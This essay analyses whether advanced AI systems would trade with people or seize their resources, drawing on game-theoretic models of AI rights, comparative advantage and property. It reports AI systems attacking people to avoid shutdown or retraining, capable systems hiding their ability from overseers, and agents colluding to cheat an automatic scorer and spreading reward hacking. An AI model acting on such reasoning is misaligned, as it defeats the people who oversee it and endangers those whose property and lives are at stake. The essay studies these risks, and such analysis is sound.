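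Joint inheritance could still leave people dependent without benefiting from the merger, like the victims in Law and Dieckmann's model. Selection through families would work at the pace of human generations, while companies can replace an AI model several times a year. Today a single AI model serves millions of unrelated households that can switch to a different one, so an algorithm's success depends very little on how many children its users have.

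## Would powerful AI systems trade with people or seize what they have?

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection only changes how common each policy is, and the AI lineages don't weigh their options. But a capable AI system with goals of its own could make the keep-or-kill comparison deliberately, estimating whether it would achieve more by trading with people or by taking their land, power stations and computers. People can make a similar comparison, since they can switch an AI system off or retrain it.

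### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this choice as a game between humans and AI systems whose goals partly conflict. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting down, retraining or taking complete control of the AI systems. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

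| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side earns more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, trace this prisoner's dilemma to the law, which treats AI systems as property. If an AI system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to replace it, and the courts and police will support the owner. The AI system therefore has a reason to attack first. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

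The game applies to AI systems in a middle range of power. People can control weaker systems without making concessions, and much stronger ones could win so easily that concessions would not matter.

### Protection from being switched off

One possible concession is a law against needlessly deleting AI systems or changing their goals, which would still let owners decide what work the systems do. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AI systems that obey under such a law get 1,500 and people get 3,500. If the AI systems attack instead, each side gets 1,000. This is exploitative cooperation with people as the exploiters, because the AI systems do better by obeying than by attacking, and people get 500 more by exploiting them than by leaving them alone.

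The arrangement is fragile. If people became kinder and let the AI systems pursue their own goals, the AI systems could get 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by staying peaceful. The two sides must also produce more than 4,000 between them, because the AI systems need more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. And because everything the AI systems gain comes out of people's share, the AI systems have reason to doubt that people will keep the law in force.

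### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war could ignore the courts. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking a peaceful opponent.

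This comparison depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack. In that case, past bargains don't reduce the incentive to attack, and peace requires each side to always expect at least 1,667 more bargains.

Salib and Goldstein also say that giving less weight to later payoffs would generally just increase the number of bargains needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If there is a 0.1% chance after each bargain that trade will end, all future bargains together are worth about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than an attack is worth. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06%. An AI system that expects people to replace it soon is in much the same position as an armed group that expects to lose its villages.

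Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side may attack because it fears that the other will. A trader whose partner attacks gets nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The next table shows how strongly each side can expect an attack and still do better by trading.

| Value of continued trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance that the other side attacks is below |
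|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights while people could still dominate them, because making that sacrifice would be a sign of good faith. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. If the AI system would gain by fighting people who trust it, the peaceful equilibrium disappears and signs of good faith do not help.

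Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But unlike the people in these cases, powerful AI systems might be able to copy themselves in minutes or manufacture replacements for their trading partners, so the evidence may not apply to them.

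War also gives both sides a reason to make a deal, though not necessarily a fair one, because it destroys resources they could have divided. Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, and both gain from any division that gives them more than that. If the AI systems have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect 72%, and people might have to settle for little more than 8%.

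Owning property could make AI systems strong enough to win a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI systems' rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving their own abilities without supervision. They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely. Courts could enforce these duties with fines, because AI systems that own property have something to lose. People could also keep an off-switch, which would make an attack riskier for AI systems even if the switch did not always work. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights need not outlaw such a switch, because the law could balance them against human rights, as it does when human rights conflict. All these safeguards depend on people remaining strong enough to enforce them.

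### Comparative advantage

Trade can keep peace between people and AI systems only while people have something to sell. They could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every kind of work, because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less other work than someone else would. In the example below, an AI system running on one chip is 100 times as productive as a person at research and five times as productive at repairing servers.

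| | Research per hour | Or repairs per hour | Research given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 100 units | 10 | 10 units |
| **Person** | 1 unit | 2 | 0.5 units |

If the AI system gives the person 2 units of research per repair, the person gets 4 units an hour instead of 1. The AI system gains 8 units per repair, because it can spend the time on research. Both gain at any rate between 0.5 and 10 units per repair.

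The AI system gains from hiring people because its chip has better uses, so the result depends on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein point out that people do not need AI chips to live, so an AI system that is short of chips may want to hire them. An AI system that is short of energy would not, because people use energy too and the system could do the same job with less energy than they need. It would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

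Salib and Goldstein hope that more powerful AI systems would end an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and that chips would then be the limit. But making chips takes energy, land and materials, which people also need. A shortage of chips may therefore be easier to overcome than a shortage of those resources.

### The horse argument

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee people a wage they can live on. Horses are the usual counterexample. They were as strong as ever when tractors and lorries arrived, but most of their work became worth less than their upkeep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

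The same could happen to the person who repairs servers if AI systems build repair robots. Suppose AI systems have driven up the price of land and power, so that the person's food, housing and energy cost the equivalent of 1.5 units of research an hour.

| AI system's cheapest alternative to hiring the person | Cost per repair | Most the person can earn per hour from repairs | Most the AI system can gain per hour by hiring |
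|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chip | 10 units | 20 units | 19 units |
| An early robot | 1 unit | 2 units | 1 unit |
| A better robot | 0.6 units | 1.2 units | 0.2 units |

With the better robot, both sides still gain from trade, but the person cannot live on the wage. The person can earn enough to live on with the early robot, but the AI system then gains at most 1 unit an hour from trade. If the AI system could produce more than that with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would do better to take them, unless it would lose too much by doing so.

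Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, makes a version of this argument in the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He points out that comparative advantage does not keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrive. He also rejects the hope that AI systems would spare the Earth because it is a small part of what they could use. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but a man with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 just because it is less than a billionth of his fortune.

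The best reply to the horse argument is that people own property, whereas horses had no claim on the wealth that tractors created. Someone whose work is worth nothing could live on rent or a share of AI companies' profits, and even a small share of a much richer economy might be plenty. This solves the problem of low wages only if AI systems respect people's property, and Yudkowsky disputes that they would.

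### Why people do not trade with ants

A related argument is that superhuman AI systems would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that ants could do much useful work, such as cleaning places that people cannot reach, and that people could easily give them food in return. The main obstacle is that people cannot tell ants what they want or agree on terms with them. The comparison fails because AI systems can already talk to people.

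Grace's reply is a good answer to the claim that a much less capable partner has nothing to offer. But communication only makes a bargain possible, not worthwhile. If a company sold ant-sized robots that cleaned more cheaply than ants, people would have no reason to hire ants, even if they could talk to them. Communication also takes time, and an AI system that works thousands of times faster than a person might finish a job itself before the person could answer. Grace's argument therefore applies best to a period when AI systems are more capable than people but do not yet have cheap robots.

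### Whether AI systems would defend people's property

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AI systems would rely on secure property too. There would probably be many of them with different goals, and each would need to trust that the others would not take what it owned. If the strongest systems seized people's property, weaker systems would have reason to fear the same treatment. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that legal rights would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people.

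Suppose an AI system owns property worth 50 units and would receive 2 units from a joint seizure of human property. Joining would leave it worse off if the seizure raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than 4 percentage points. If it owned 500 units, an increase of more than 0.4 points would be enough. The richer AI systems become compared with people, the less they gain by seizing human property and the more they could lose if property becomes insecure.

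The best answer to Barnett is that a property rule can protect insiders and exclude everyone else. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous people. AI systems could likewise agree to protect only one another's property. They would be safe under this rule as long as they all expected it to keep covering them. Weaker systems would have less reason to expect this if AI systems differed greatly in power.

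Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another, but the sides might not divide neatly into people and machines. A weaker AI system might join people against a stronger one, and a system that earned its income from human customers would lose them in a war. People might also side with AI systems against other people, for example to defeat a rival state. Any AI systems that seized human property would then have to divide it, which can easily break up a coalition. That might discourage an attack, but it could also lead to more fighting after people had lost everything.

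AI systems that care about people might not be reliable defenders either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AI systems that each place some value on human welfare and choose how much to give to people. The more the others give, the less difference an extra gift makes, so each system has a reason to leave the giving to others.

People may also struggle to tell which AI systems are their allies. In another part of the model, people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, because the risk of misalignment would be too great. A capable system therefore gains by hiding its ability if doing so takes little effort and usually works, even when the system is aligned with human interests.

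### What AI agents have done together

AI agents have already acted together without anyone telling them to. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion that Lo and Zhao describe and found that the agents had communicated with each other although they were supposed to work in isolation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. The agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people.

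The agents were therefore willing to make sacrifices for a joint project. But unlike in a seizure of property, one agent's success in cheating the scorer took nothing from the others, so they had nothing to fight over. Most of the activity also came from a single model, so the incident provides little evidence about whether different AI systems would unite.

It is also unclear how far the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that joined in may therefore have needed little persuasion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks some found the board by accident. It suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to do what other agents ask and copy what they do, even when those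 agents are misbehaving.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that agents copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed only honest work by teammates, 4% of agents cheated, but 94% did when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

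Agents could also discourage one another from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

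Agents may disagree even within one group. The technology site tbreak describes how a method of passing off fake proofs spread quickly through a group of research agents. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

Rapid copying could help AI systems unite against people, but warnings and refusals could help people find AI allies. None of these agents had property to lose or had to choose between human and AI partners. A more direct test would give agents from several developers their own assets and let them decide whether to join in seizing human participants' assets.

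### How people treat cooperative machines

An AI system choosing a side might also consider how people treat machines that cooperate with them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with human or AI partners. Participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but were less cooperative towards them, though only when this served the participants' own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* gives the example of a driver who would give way to another driver but not to a self-driving car.

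This behaviour is not universal. When researchers compared two countries, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan treated both alike. In an online experiment with 1,198 participants, people also showed more concern for a machine's earnings when they knew a person would receive them. People might therefore treat an AI system that owned its earnings worse than one that worked for somebody.

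Machines can get people to cooperate more by refusing to be exploited. In an experiment with 1,152 participants, researchers gave language-model agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and let them communicate with the people they played. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people did with one another. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against the AI chatbot GPT-5.2, and the players could also chat with it. Cooperation was high and initially close to the level in an earlier experiment in which 108 people played one another.

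These games involve little risk to the players, so they are poor evidence about whether people would start a war with AI systems. They are more relevant to whether people would respect AI systems' rights. If people feel little guilt about cheating a machine, its property is safe only while courts protect it or people expect to gain more from future trade than from taking it.
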